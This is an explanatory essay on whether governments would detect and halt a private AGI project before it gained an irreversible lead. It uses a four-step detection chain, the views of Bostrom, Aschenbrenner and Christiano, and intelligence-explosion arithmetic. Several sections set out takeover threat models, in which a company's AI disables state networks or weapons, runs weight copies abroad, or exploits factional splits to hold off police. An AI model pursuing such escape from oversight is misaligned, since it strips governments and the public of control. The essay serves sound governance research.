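# Would governments notice and stop a private AGI project in time?

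## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Such a system could give its owner economic, scientific and perhaps military advantages, and some writers on AI governance think these could grow until no state could take them away. Governments could use laws, police, intelligence services and armies to prevent this, but only if officials understand what a company has built while they can still act. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether states would see such a project coming. The leading AI companies have since become famous, and almost every government now knows that they exist and what they hope to build. It is harder to tell from outside how far their work has progressed, and officials who do know may still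 fail to act.

Suppose a company finishes training a new model in March and keeps it in-house. Its researchers give the model small jobs at first, then larger ones. By June the model does most of the company's AI research, including writing code, proposing and running experiments, and interpreting the results. Its work goes into a successor that does the same job faster. Customers keep using an older product and notice nothing. In November an employee describes all this to a government official. By then the company, which may have broken no law, is two models further on. Officials have to work out whether the account is true, whether it matters, what the law lets them do, and whether acting would still make a difference.

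### Models and the companies that build them

Writers on AI define AGI slightly differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, reserves the term for a system that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports a looser usage, in which automating most human tasks is enough. A company and a government could therefore disagree in good faith about whether AGI has arrived. The scenario above does not require AGI by either definition, since a model that was good at AI research and mediocre at everything else could start it. Superintelligence is a further stage, in which AI far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

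A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53, a transparency law of September 2025, defines the term more exactly, by computing power. According to its text in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. The law places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a group of mainly Chinese companies and institutes with some foreign experts, instead defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no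 fixed threshold for computing power.

Each method has a drawback for a government that wants early notice. A company can work out before training starts whether it will cross a numerical threshold, and an outsider with good information about its chips can make a fair guess. But the number is a weak guide to ability, and a developer that found a more efficient method could build a frontier model while staying below the threshold. A definition by ability avoids that error, but someone must test the model first, usually the company itself. The California law partly addresses these problems by requiring the state's Department of Technology, from 2027, to recommend each year whether to change the definitions and to consider whether outsiders could verify who falls under them.

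In December 2026 the best-known frontier developers are American. The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026) lists Anthropic and Google as the chief competitors of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has long been publicly traded. Anthropic went public in November, the first major AI lab to do so according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX, a rocket company with an AI division, had listed its shares in June. OpenAI is still private and now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Amadori and colleagues count Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba among the established firms that have also begun pursuing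 superintelligence.

None of these companies is a state body. "Private" here means owned and controlled outside the state, whether or not a company's shares are publicly traded. Anthropic is therefore as private as OpenAI, even though it became a publicly traded company in November 2026.

### Compute, weights and internal use

Developers train models using compute, the computing power of specialised chips. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts an enormous set of numbers inside the model until the model's outputs improve. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

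Frontier compute fills large buildings and uses a great deal of electricity, so a company cannot hide it well or move it quickly. Weights, by contrast, are a computer file. A government that shut a data centre would halt the training there, but if a copy of the weights were stored elsewhere, the company or a thief could start the model again on other machines.

Internal use is a company's use of a model for its own work, including AI research, before or without releasing it. In the scenario, everything important happens at this stage, but many of the checks on AI models come later, at release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, observes that many companies' safety policies, and much of the work of outside testers, have concentrated on examining a model before the public gets it. A model that speeds up its maker's research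 can matter a great deal while it has no buyers, so this approach suits it less well than it suits a car, whose main danger is to the buyer.

The law can make the same distinction. The California text on AGORA defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and giving an outsider access mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A model used only by its developer's staff is therefore not legally deployed, however much work it does. The statute covers internal use in separate provisions.

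### What a fait accompli is

The concern about governments acting too late is that they will face a fait accompli, a change made before others can respond, which they must then accept or reverse at a greater sacrifice than they are willing or able to make. Scholars of international relations developed the idea mostly by studying territorial disputes. They contrast it with coercion, in which a state threatens another to get its consent, however grudging. In a fait accompli, the state takes what it wants first, and the victim must then accept the loss or start a fight to undo it.

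Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University (not Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI), has counted how often each method has worked. According to his research, as quoted in The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*, states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times between 1918 and 2016, while only thirteen publicly declared threats led to a handover. Because these figures count only cases where land changed hands, they show which method has gained states more territory but not how often attempts fail. His later book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024. According to the summary in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), states before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, whereas today they more often seize a small region and then try to avoid war. They do not always succeed, and Altman traces many wars since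 1945 to states that seized land after misjudging what the other side would tolerate.

The idea applies to more than land. War on the Rocks, a publication on security policy, gives the example of Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser, who nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956 in a single step and without threatening to do so first. French investors and the British government had owned most of the canal company. Britain and France joined Israel in a war to reverse the seizure, then withdrew under American pressure, and Egypt kept the canal. They had the military strength to retake it but could not withstand the diplomatic and financial pressure that came with holding it.

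An AI company would differ from a land-grabbing state in at least two ways. A government that loses a province knows it by the next morning, but the officials in the scenario don't know for five months that anything has changed. And a state that seizes land intends to present its rival with an accomplished fact, while a company might do so unintentionally, just by working fast and telling nobody.

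### Two ways it could happen with AI

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its publisher describes as closer to work in progress, sketches one way a single project could gain a lead that nobody can overcome. AGI takes over AI research, and progress accelerates sharply in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Unless "quickly checked by other actors", the first project to reach superintelligence then gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, including states. That project might then automate almost the whole economy, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or block every competing project by sabotage, persuasion or force. Forethought calls these examples speculative.

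Even a small initial lead might be enough. According to Amadori and colleagues, those who expect this outcome reason that once AI systems do the research, the project with the best system also improves fastest, so the gap widens by itself. The same survey describes a large and varied group of experts who reject the conclusion. They expect AI to take over much, perhaps nearly all, of the work that people now do, without giving one actor the means to prevail over everybody else. If they are right, a fait accompli of this form cannot occur, though a company could still become very powerful.

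The other form can occur without a runaway leader. A technology spreads through offices, hospitals, banks and ministries until withdrawing it would do more damage than anyone will accept. Bengio and colleagues call the extreme case "passive loss of control", in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control. Adoption can be fast. By their count, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and in some countries more than half the population used AI. If a government concluded some years from now that a widely used model was unsafe, it could order the model's withdrawal, but hospitals would slow down and the government would have to explain why to the public.

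A developer can also cause this in an afternoon by publishing a model's weights. Once strangers have downloaded them, a government can't get the copies back by giving the developer an order.

A state could not reverse an unbeatable lead. It might still have the power to end a deep dependence but be unwilling to use it, because doing so would hurt its own citizens. A research lead can also grow in secret within months, while dependence grows publicly over years, with no clear point at which it becomes an emergency. Dependence is similar in this way to the small seizures in Altman's data, each too minor to justify a war. The two forms can also combine, since a government would find it harder to raid a company whose models run the country's payment systems.

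### Four steps, any of which can fail

Forethought thinks a private company is less likely to become dominant than a government-led project or an international consortium. The company's government starts with far greater force, can monitor the company, and can take control once "it's clear that the company is becoming extremely powerful". To take control, the government must see a sign of this growing power, believe it, decide what to do, and act.

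To see a sign, some official must receive information that distinguishes this project from ordinary progress, which doesn't happen until November in the scenario. To believe it, officials must accept the alarming explanation rather than conclude that the employee has a grievance or that the company is exaggerating to impress investors. Someone with authority must then choose a response, but the people who understand the evidence may work in a different agency from those who can sign the order. Finally, the order must take effect on machines, files and staff, possibly while the company fights it in court.

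The middle steps are hard because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for proof leaves the public exposed. A decision to leave a project alone can therefore be reasonable, and it counts as a failure here only if the government would have stopped the project had it understood the facts.

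The arithmetic of a chain is unforgiving. Write *p*₁ for the chance that a government sees a sign in time, *p*₂ for the chance that it believes the sign once it has seen it, and *p*₃ and *p*₄ for the chances that it then decides to intervene and that the intervention works. The chance of a successful response is the product:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

If each of the four steps had an 80 per cent chance of success, the government would succeed about 41 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, it would succeed about 66 per cent of the time. If three steps were certain and the fourth had a one in ten chance, it would succeed one time in ten. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but they show why excellent intelligence cannot make up for the lack of a usable legal power, and why a strong legal power is of little use to officials who never learn that they need it.

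The time taken by each step in the chain adds up in the same way. Suppose the project in the scenario becomes impossible to stop six months after June. Officials who hear of it in November have used five of those months on the first step and have one left for the other three.

The chain is less fragile than it may look, for two reasons. First, a government can try more than once. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues includes a process similar to the four steps, "observe-orient-decide-act", which decision-makers repeat, correcting themselves as results come in. Officials who dismiss a warning in July may believe a second one in September, so a failure is final only if it lasts until it is too late to intervene. Second, more than one government can try. The state where a company has its headquarters can use its own courts and police. Other states mostly cannot, but they may have spies, diplomatic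 pressure or control over supplies that the company needs. Each government must complete the four steps itself, but one government's success could be enough.

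## The case that states will be late and the case that they will step in

### What Bostrom expected in 2014

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly considers whether national or international authorities would see an intelligence explosion coming. Bostrom observed that intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because almost everyone thought superintelligence was a remote prospect. If prestigious scientists came to think it might be close, he reasoned, the major agencies would probably start to monitor the researchers involved. A government could then promptly nationalise any project on its territory that made enough progress, and a powerful state might steal or destroy a foreign one.

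The difficulty of monitoring depended on its purpose. A government that only wanted to keep track of the leading project could watch the few best-funded ones, but one that wanted to prevent all unauthorised work would also have to watch many small groups and individuals. Bostrom thought AI research was hard to monitor because it "requires only a personal computer". Agencies could still identify most of the capable people from their papers, degrees and conference talks. A project that was secret from the start would be harder to detect because it could pose as an ordinary software business. Only highly skilled people reading its code could tell the difference, and they would have time to check only a few suspects.

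Some of this is out of date, because expert opinion and parts of the American government have shifted. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The annual defence act (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*) then required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says the committee is made up of senior defence officials who are to forecast AI development, assess what adversaries are doing and plan for systems such as AGI.

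Frontier training also now needs far more compute than a personal computer can supply, so a government watching a few rich companies is watching most of those that could build AGI first. However, in *IV. The Project* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner notes that companies had begun to keep secret important methods that they would have published a couple of years earlier. An agency can therefore find the researchers more easily than in 2014, but it learns less from what they publish. It still needs Bostrom's skilled readers of code, but now to judge how far a famous company has got.

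Bostrom thought officials might misjudge the situation. Bureaucracies might be too rigid to grasp what outsiders could see, the subject might become taboo or associated with charlatans, or companies might lobby to protect a profitable business. He concluded that nobody could rule out a total intelligence failure, especially if the breakthrough came before the issue was publicly prominent.

State control of AI companies is now a prominent topic and no longer taboo, at least in the United States. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, urged the American left to expropriate the companies. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accused Republicans of hypocrisy for wanting the state to own stakes in them, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed any such control. But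 people can argue for years about who should own these companies without asking whether officials would recognise AGI if a company had it.

### Four premises of the case for lateness

The pessimistic case can be set out as four premises.

1. Officials discount claims that AGI is near.
2. The company has reasons to keep its actual progress quiet.
3. The decisive progress comes suddenly.
4. The advantage it brings is final.

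Discounting and secrecy delay officials' understanding of what is happening, and sudden progress shortens the time they have left to act. Finality makes a late response useless. Without it, a government that responded late would suffer heavy losses but could still recover control.

**Officials discount companies' plans to build AGI.** For years several companies said openly that they meant to build AGI, and governments treated them much like other exciting technology firms. Governments would have reacted differently to a company that announced a private nuclear arsenal. People who found this strange suggested that officials took the claims for marketing, were incompetent, or expected AGI to arrive too gradually to make one company dominant. A more charitable explanation is that governments hear many grand plans, such as settling Mars or replacing national currencies, and respond only to the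 parts that are already happening, for example by buying rocket launches and prosecuting investment fraud. This is usually sensible, but it fails with a technology whose final stage moves too quickly to deal with once it arrives.

The Pentagon committee counts against this premise, though it may not change what anyone does. Stronger evidence against it would be an agency that had rehearsed an intervention or posted technical staff to follow a company's unreleased work. Records showing that officials received specific evidence of a breakthrough and dismissed it as hype would strongly support the premise. Outsiders can infer little from agencies' silence. A reader commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of Bostrom's chapter written for a reading group, pointed out that the agencies' apparent lack of interest might be a pretence.

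**The company keeps quiet.** A leading company has plenty to lose if people believe its claims of progress. Rivals may copy its methods, and Bostrom noted that a frontrunner might be especially vulnerable to expropriation, taxation or a forced break-up. But it also needs investors, customers and staff, which gives it a reason to exaggerate. It can satisfy both motives by making bold claims about the future while saying little about its current results. For officials this may be worse than silence, because people who hear such claims for years learn to ignore them.

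Employees are usually the weak point in such secrecy. Bostrom observed that an AI system, unlike a human organisation, would have no disgruntled staff for a rival to bribe or poach. A company that handed its research over to models would therefore have fewer people who could report it. In the previous section's scenario, the government learns of the project from an employee, and the number of employees who could report it may fall each year.

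The premise would gain support if a company turned out to have used a much stronger model for months before any official knew, and lose support if companies regularly told governments about important internal results before they had a product to sell. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an assessment from mid-2026, describes one case against it. Anthropic said publicly that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software weaknesses, withheld it from general release, and offered to work with the US government on the danger. A company that only wanted to avoid official attention would be unlikely to do this. But Anthropic chose what to disclose, and a dangerous ability is easier to admit when it also advertises the company's skill.

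**The decisive progress is sudden.** In an example of Bostrom's, a project takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. After nine months it reaches the "crossover", the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than all the people and organisations working on it. Bostrom used the example to show that a rival six months behind would not have reached the crossover when the leader finished. On the same timeline, a government would have a year to act if officials recognised the project as soon as it reached human-level AI, but only three months if they needed the crossover to convince them.

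Whether governments act in time depends heavily on the order in which AI gains abilities. If AI can do many ordinary jobs for some years before it can do AI research, the economic upheaval would alarm governments while they still had time to bring the largest computing clusters under control. If the same system is the first to do both, governments would get their first convincing warning when it was already too late.

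The events of 2026 fall between these two possibilities. According to the Cairo Review, the hacking ability of Mythos pushed Washington towards closer oversight. In June, Anthropic published an essay saying that models were getting closer to improving themselves without human intervention. The alarm therefore came before self-improvement of this kind, but perhaps not long before, since the Cairo Review's article suggests it may be less than a year away. If several years pass without it, the premise that progress will be sudden will look weaker. A large jump in ability inside one company, with no comparable jump in the models the public can use, would strengthen that premise.

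**The advantage would be decisive.** Elsewhere in *Situational Awareness*, the series that includes *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He adds that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of only months could be decisive. He is writing about rival states, but the reasoning would also apply to a company that faced its own government.

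Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued against this in a contribution to Grace's summary. In his view, a small group with a technical lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it usually gains most by selling its technology, which spreads it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a company spending $100 billion a year would need a hundredfold rise, so the growth of AI budgets has weakened the argument.

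Growth has not weakened another of Christiano's points. He thought a firm that came to dominate the economy was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing other people's. Wealth alone cannot stop a state from using force, so the company's advantage would be final only if its AI could do so, for example by disabling the state's computers or weapons.

Nobody can safely test in advance whether a developer's lead would become permanent. The best indirect evidence is how long leads last. A permanent lead becomes less likely if competitors keep matching the leader within months even as AI takes over more of the research, and more likely if leads lengthen as it does.

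### Why others expect the state to step in

The opposing case has four premises too.

1. Evidence builds up before AGI arrives, because progress is fairly steady.
2. National security officials understand what the evidence means for state power, even if most politicians do not.
3. They can apply informal pressure before anyone passes a law.
4. The company's staff, leaders and machines remain within reach of a state that has a monopoly on force.

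Those who expect states to step in think the debate focuses too much on nationalisation, which many people dismiss as clumsy and slow. They imagine a more modest approach, in which two officials visit each leading company and politely ask to be kept informed about its progress towards AGI. The officials say that the visit is unofficial and that everyone would prefer to keep Congress and the president out of it. As AGI seems closer, they ask for more, until the government has a say in every important decision. A company that refused could face prosecution under export or security laws, and few executives would want to test those laws in court against a frightened government.

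This argument requires only a few capable people in the security services, not a majority in parliament or even a minister who understands AI. Its supporters admit that American intelligence agencies face limits on what they may do at home, and that officials may act too late to stop the methods spreading to other companies and countries. Government control could itself be dangerous, since it might start a race between states or put the technology in the hands of a leader who abused it.

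In 2026, according to the Cairo Review, the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 intended for the public, because officials believed people could get round its safeguards. Cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and the White House appear to have improvised the decision together. Several AI executives reportedly now believe the government expects early access to their new models, whether or not a law requires it.

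So officials can act quickly without a new statute. The episode is weaker evidence that they would notice a project on their own, because Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted them to the problem. It also concerned a finished model that Anthropic wanted to release, and a model kept for internal use might never cause a similar dispute.

Evidence of steady progress suggests that officials will have some warning, as long as tests of public models keep giving a fair idea of what companies have in-house. The signs are mixed on whether security officials will understand that warning. According to the Cairo Review, the executive order on frontier AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 treats the technology mainly as a problem of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. An official can take an AI model very seriously as a hacking tool without ever asking how much of its maker's research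 it does. This part of the case that states will step in would be much stronger if agencies began asking that question and insisting on an answer.

Informal pressure also works only if companies give way. In early 2026, Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon because it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A company willing to defy the Pentagon publicly might also resist a private request to slow its research. A clear case of a company changing its internal plans at an official's private request would be evidence that such pressure can work, though the public might not hear of it for years.

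The claim that the company stays within reach is the safest of the four for now. Its researchers have to live in some country, and moving abroad would only put them under another government's police. The claim would fail if copies of the model weights were already running in many countries. It would also fail if the company's AI had become strong enough to resist the state, which is the same event that would make the company's advantage final. The two cases disagree mainly about how long governments will be able to overpower an AI company, and less about whether they could do so today.

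### Carrigan's charge of naivety

Mark Carrigan, an academic at the University of Manchester, argues in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* that Bostrom is politically naive. He objects in particular to the assumption that technology firms are not already bound up with the national security apparatus. Bostrom's account, in which the state watches the company from outside and eventually steps in, is wrong if the two already depend on each other.

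Later evidence supports the factual part of Carrigan's objection. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, to help with cyber operations against China, and that a former director of the agency joined OpenAI's board. It is less clear whether such ties make a late response more likely. They should help the state notice a project, since officials who work beside a company's engineers learn things an inspector would miss. They may also make the state reluctant to stop a supplier its own operations depend on. The Cairo Review predicts that a government in that position will demand assured access and the right to override the company, neither of which requires halting the company's work.

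China's government can already steer AI companies through procurement, licensing, party channels and the allocation of computing power, so it has less need to seize them. According to the Cairo Review, the danger in China is that the state steers so heavily that it drives away talent and slows research, while the danger in the United States is that companies stay independent until a crisis forces a rushed intervention. A company could therefore find it easier to surprise the US government than the Chinese government.

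### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

Aschenbrenner predicted a larger government role than those who expect quiet visits from officials. He wrote in his essay that the US government would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration of AI's abilities or the discovery that Chinese spies had penetrated the leading companies. The companies would then more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not insist on literal state ownership, and thought the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

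According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays. The fund gave him a reason to persuade people that AGI was near, but no obvious reason to tell them that the government would take charge of it.

Aschenbrenner, often cited as the leading proponent of the view that states will step in, agreed with much of the case that they will be late. He expected the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", and his two historical comparisons show how much the delay could vary. In early 2020 American officials dismissed the danger of Covid-19, then within weeks shut down the country and spent more than a tenth of national income. The atomic bomb project was slower to start. Albert Einstein signed a letter of warning to President Roosevelt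 in 1939, but the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941. In Bostrom's twelve-month example, a response as fast as the one to Covid would come with time to spare, while one as slow as the bomb project would come a year after superintelligence.

Neither comparison is very close. Covid visibly filled hospitals, and no company was trying to hide the virus. With the bomb, the government was starting its own project, which is easier than stopping someone else's.

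Aschenbrenner was unsure whether the government would understand the situation a couple of years before the intelligence explosion or only in the middle of it, but he thought the state would end up in charge in either case. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in the same essay that it is quite plausible that the head of a private AI company could gain the power to overthrow the US government. If so, officials who step in during the explosion may be unable to take charge. His evidence supports the prediction that the government will eventually want control, but it gives much less reason to think that the government could still take control if it acted late.

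Another objection is to the word "inevitable", since much of Aschenbrenner's reasoning would also apply to electricity, which grew quickly, gives a great advantage to whoever has it, and is essential to every modern army. Yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for electricity. Private firms supply most of it, as they do steel, explosives and computing. Armed forces buy what they need and keep only the last few steps of weapon-making secret. Nuclear weapons are the exception. If a general AI model is a raw material that becomes a weapon only after much specialised work, the state can guard that work and leave the industry alone.

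The reply is that AI has a bottleneck that electricity lacks. A frontier model is extremely expensive to train but cheap to copy, and adapting it to a new task has so far been fairly easy, so whoever steals the weights gets most of the value at once. Mythos, a general-purpose model, offers some support for this. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Knowing how much extra work the agency had to do to adapt it would help settle the argument, but that information is presumably classified.

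The comparison with electricity offers limited comfort to a government that wants to avoid a fait accompli, because a state that dealt with AI companies only as a customer might know very little about how they use models internally.

By mid-2026 the United States had moved some way towards Aschenbrenner's forecast but had not fulfilled it. The Cairo Review judged that the country was not close to formal nationalisation. It expected control to grow in stages, from reporting and testing to conditions on training and release, and then to secure facilities and joint work with the military. Seizure would become a serious option only if those measures failed or a crisis occurred. One trigger it lists for going further is officials learning too late about a major training run or jump in ability, so the government might take firm control because it had already missed something.

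Aschenbrenner's description is loose enough that close defence contracts might satisfy it. A stricter test would be who makes the companies' decisions. If the companies still choose at the end of 2028 which models to train and how much of their research to hand over to those models, his forecast will have failed, even if they have signed many contracts with the Pentagon.

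## When it would be too late to intervene

A government that tries to take control of an AI company may act too late. In the extreme case, the company already has a decisive strategic advantage, which Katja Grace describes in her summary as a lead "sufficient for complete world domination." Long before that point, a company could do something its own government could not reverse.

A project can also give its country the means to dominate the world and still have no power over that country. A participant in Grace's reading group suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 by dropping atomic bombs on Soviet cities before the Soviet Union had its own. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace pointed out that even if the country could have done it, a small group within the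 bomb project would have found it hard to do the same. Although the scientists understood the weapon, the armed forces held the bombs and the aircraft.

### What a company would need to hold out

An AI company controls its own models, so it is better placed to resist intervention than those scientists. But police can arrest its managers, courts can freeze its accounts, and a utility can cut the power to its data centres. The company would need a way to counter all these measures at once, such as an AI able to disable the state's networks, or copies of the weights already running abroad.

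A private AGI project might also find allies inside the state. The reading group discussed the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men overthrew empires of millions. Sceptics objected that the Spaniards owed much of their success to disease and to the many local rebels who joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, replied in Grace's comment thread that an AGI would have local helpers too, and that its rise might look like a war between human factions. A company could similarly benefit from taking sides in a dispute within its own government, because police will hesitate to raid a company that the president is relying on to defeat his opponents.

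### The 10,000-fold calculation

Christiano's figure of a 10,000-fold rise in productivity roughly measures how far a small team is from such power. After that rise, a team with a billion dollars would produce as much as $10 trillion buys, about an eighth of world output in 2014. Christiano called this a modest fraction of the total. He added that after a 1,000-fold rise, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

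A reader of Grace's summary thought this set the bar too high, because a project need not outproduce the world if it can overpower a well-chosen part of it, such as all the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth faster than the world economy grows. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, which takes large investments in people and equipment. He therefore expected a dominant firm to be the victim of confiscation. But he thought that if some resource, such as the capacity to do AI research, suddenly became far more important, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent.

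A company facing only its own government would need a smaller increase in output. The United States spends roughly a trillion dollars a year on defence, so a company with a budget of $100 billion would need only a tenfold increase to match that in value. But the additional output would be code, designs and research, and turning those into weapons would take factories, which are slow to build and easy to see. Unless its AI could win by attacking the state's computers, a few hundred police officers might still defeat the company, even if it were richer than the Pentagon.

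### An intelligence explosion from software alone

A rise in productivity would be harder to notice if it came from better software on chips the company already had. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI systems able to do all of AI research themselves could set off runaway progress without more chips. Whether this happens depends largely on a number researchers call *r*.

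Software here means a model's algorithms and training methods, and its efficiency is how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do with it. The parameter *r* is the number of times this efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Doubling that effort makes the software four times as efficient if *r* is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if *r* is 0.5.

Now suppose that AI does the research. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling also takes more effort than the last, because the easiest discoveries come first. If *r* is 1, the effort required doubles as well, so every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is 2, the effort required rises only 1.4 times while the workforce doubles, so the next doubling comes sooner. In general, each doubling takes

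2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. This is less than one, and progress therefore accelerates, whenever *r* is above 1.

The table shows how long the software's efficiency would take to double seven times. The resulting 128-fold gain roughly matches the hundredfold rise that Christiano's arithmetic implies for a company spending $100 billion. A first doubling in nine months is close to the recent average. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The last column assumes a company that starts at twice this pace.

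| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Seven doublings, if the first takes 9 months | Seven doublings, if the first takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 112 months | 56 months |
| 1 | the same | 63 months | 32 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 46 months | 23 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 28 months | 14 months |

Nobody knows *r* well. Eth and Davidson conclude from past improvements in AI algorithms that it could be high enough for a runaway process. Researchers estimate it by dividing the number of times efficiency doubled over some period by the number of times total research effort doubled over the same period. A 700-fold improvement is about nine and a half doublings. If effort doubled seven times, *r* would be about 1.35, but if effort doubled twelve times, it would be about 0.8. The estimate therefore depends on whether effort means only the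 number of researchers or also includes the chips they use for experiments, and companies publish little about either. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, say that the data and assumptions behind this debate are less reliable than most people realise.

Cunningham and colleagues used a different test, which applies to AI that assists human researchers as well as AI that replaces them. They measured AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. By their calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and they think it is rising. This is compatible with Eth and Davidson's argument, because the feedback could be too weak while people still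 do part of the work and become strong enough once AI does all of it.

### What could slow it

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. The table shows one way he could be wrong, since progress slows if *r* is below 1, even when machines do all the research. Progress could also slow if it requires something that better software cannot supply.

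Compute for experiments is the most likely shortage. Researchers have to train models to find out whether a new training method works. A company that gained a million AI researchers but no additional chips would have a long queue of experiments waiting to run. If waiting for experiments takes up a third of the time in a research project, and nothing can shorten it, even infinitely fast researchers could only triple the pace.

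Eth and Davidson think there are ways around both this problem and the months it takes to train a large model from scratch. Better algorithms have let experiments and training runs use less compute in the past, so both obstacles may shrink as the software improves. Cunningham and colleagues are less sure. They point out that algorithmic progress has depended on growing compute, and that shortages of power or capital could limit that growth. Good training data could also run short, and people could remain a bottleneck if AI lacks the judgement to choose promising questions.

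Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad ability. AI might become much better at improving its own scores without becoming much better at work in the wider world. This gap gives governments a margin of safety, because high scores on research tests wouldn't by themselves enable a company to resist the police. But the acceleration could be dangerous even if it eventually slowed, because a company might already be beyond the government's control after, say, seven doublings.

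### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

Kokotajlo has argued that a lead could become decisive even if progress were fairly gradual. In the industrial era, a country with technology thirty years ahead of everyone else's could probably have defeated any rival. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, a three-year lead would be equally large, and at a hundred times the speed, a lead of under four months would be enough. Rivals normally catch up by hiring away staff, spying or reading what the leader publishes. Kokotajlo expected these channels to speed up much less than research itself, since a human spy would still have to rise through the ranks. The leader could also use everything its competitors published or sold while keeping its own discoveries secret.

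Kokotajlo's critics replied that keeping discoveries secret is expensive. A company that sells its technology can spend the proceeds on chips, while one that hoards it must rely on its investors' money. Kokotajlo pointed to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which had gone for years without making a profit. The critics answered that relying on investors would not work in an economy growing very fast because of AI. Investors who could afford to fund a leading laboratory one year would be poor relative to the rest of the economy the next, unless the laboratory sold something. Kokotajlo accepted that the lead of a company that hoarded its technology would then shrink.

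The objection is weaker now because companies have found a way to sell what a technology produces while keeping the technology secret. Google has long done this with its search methods, and AI companies do it when they let customers query a model without giving them its weights. A company can therefore earn money from last year's model while keeping this year's for its own research.

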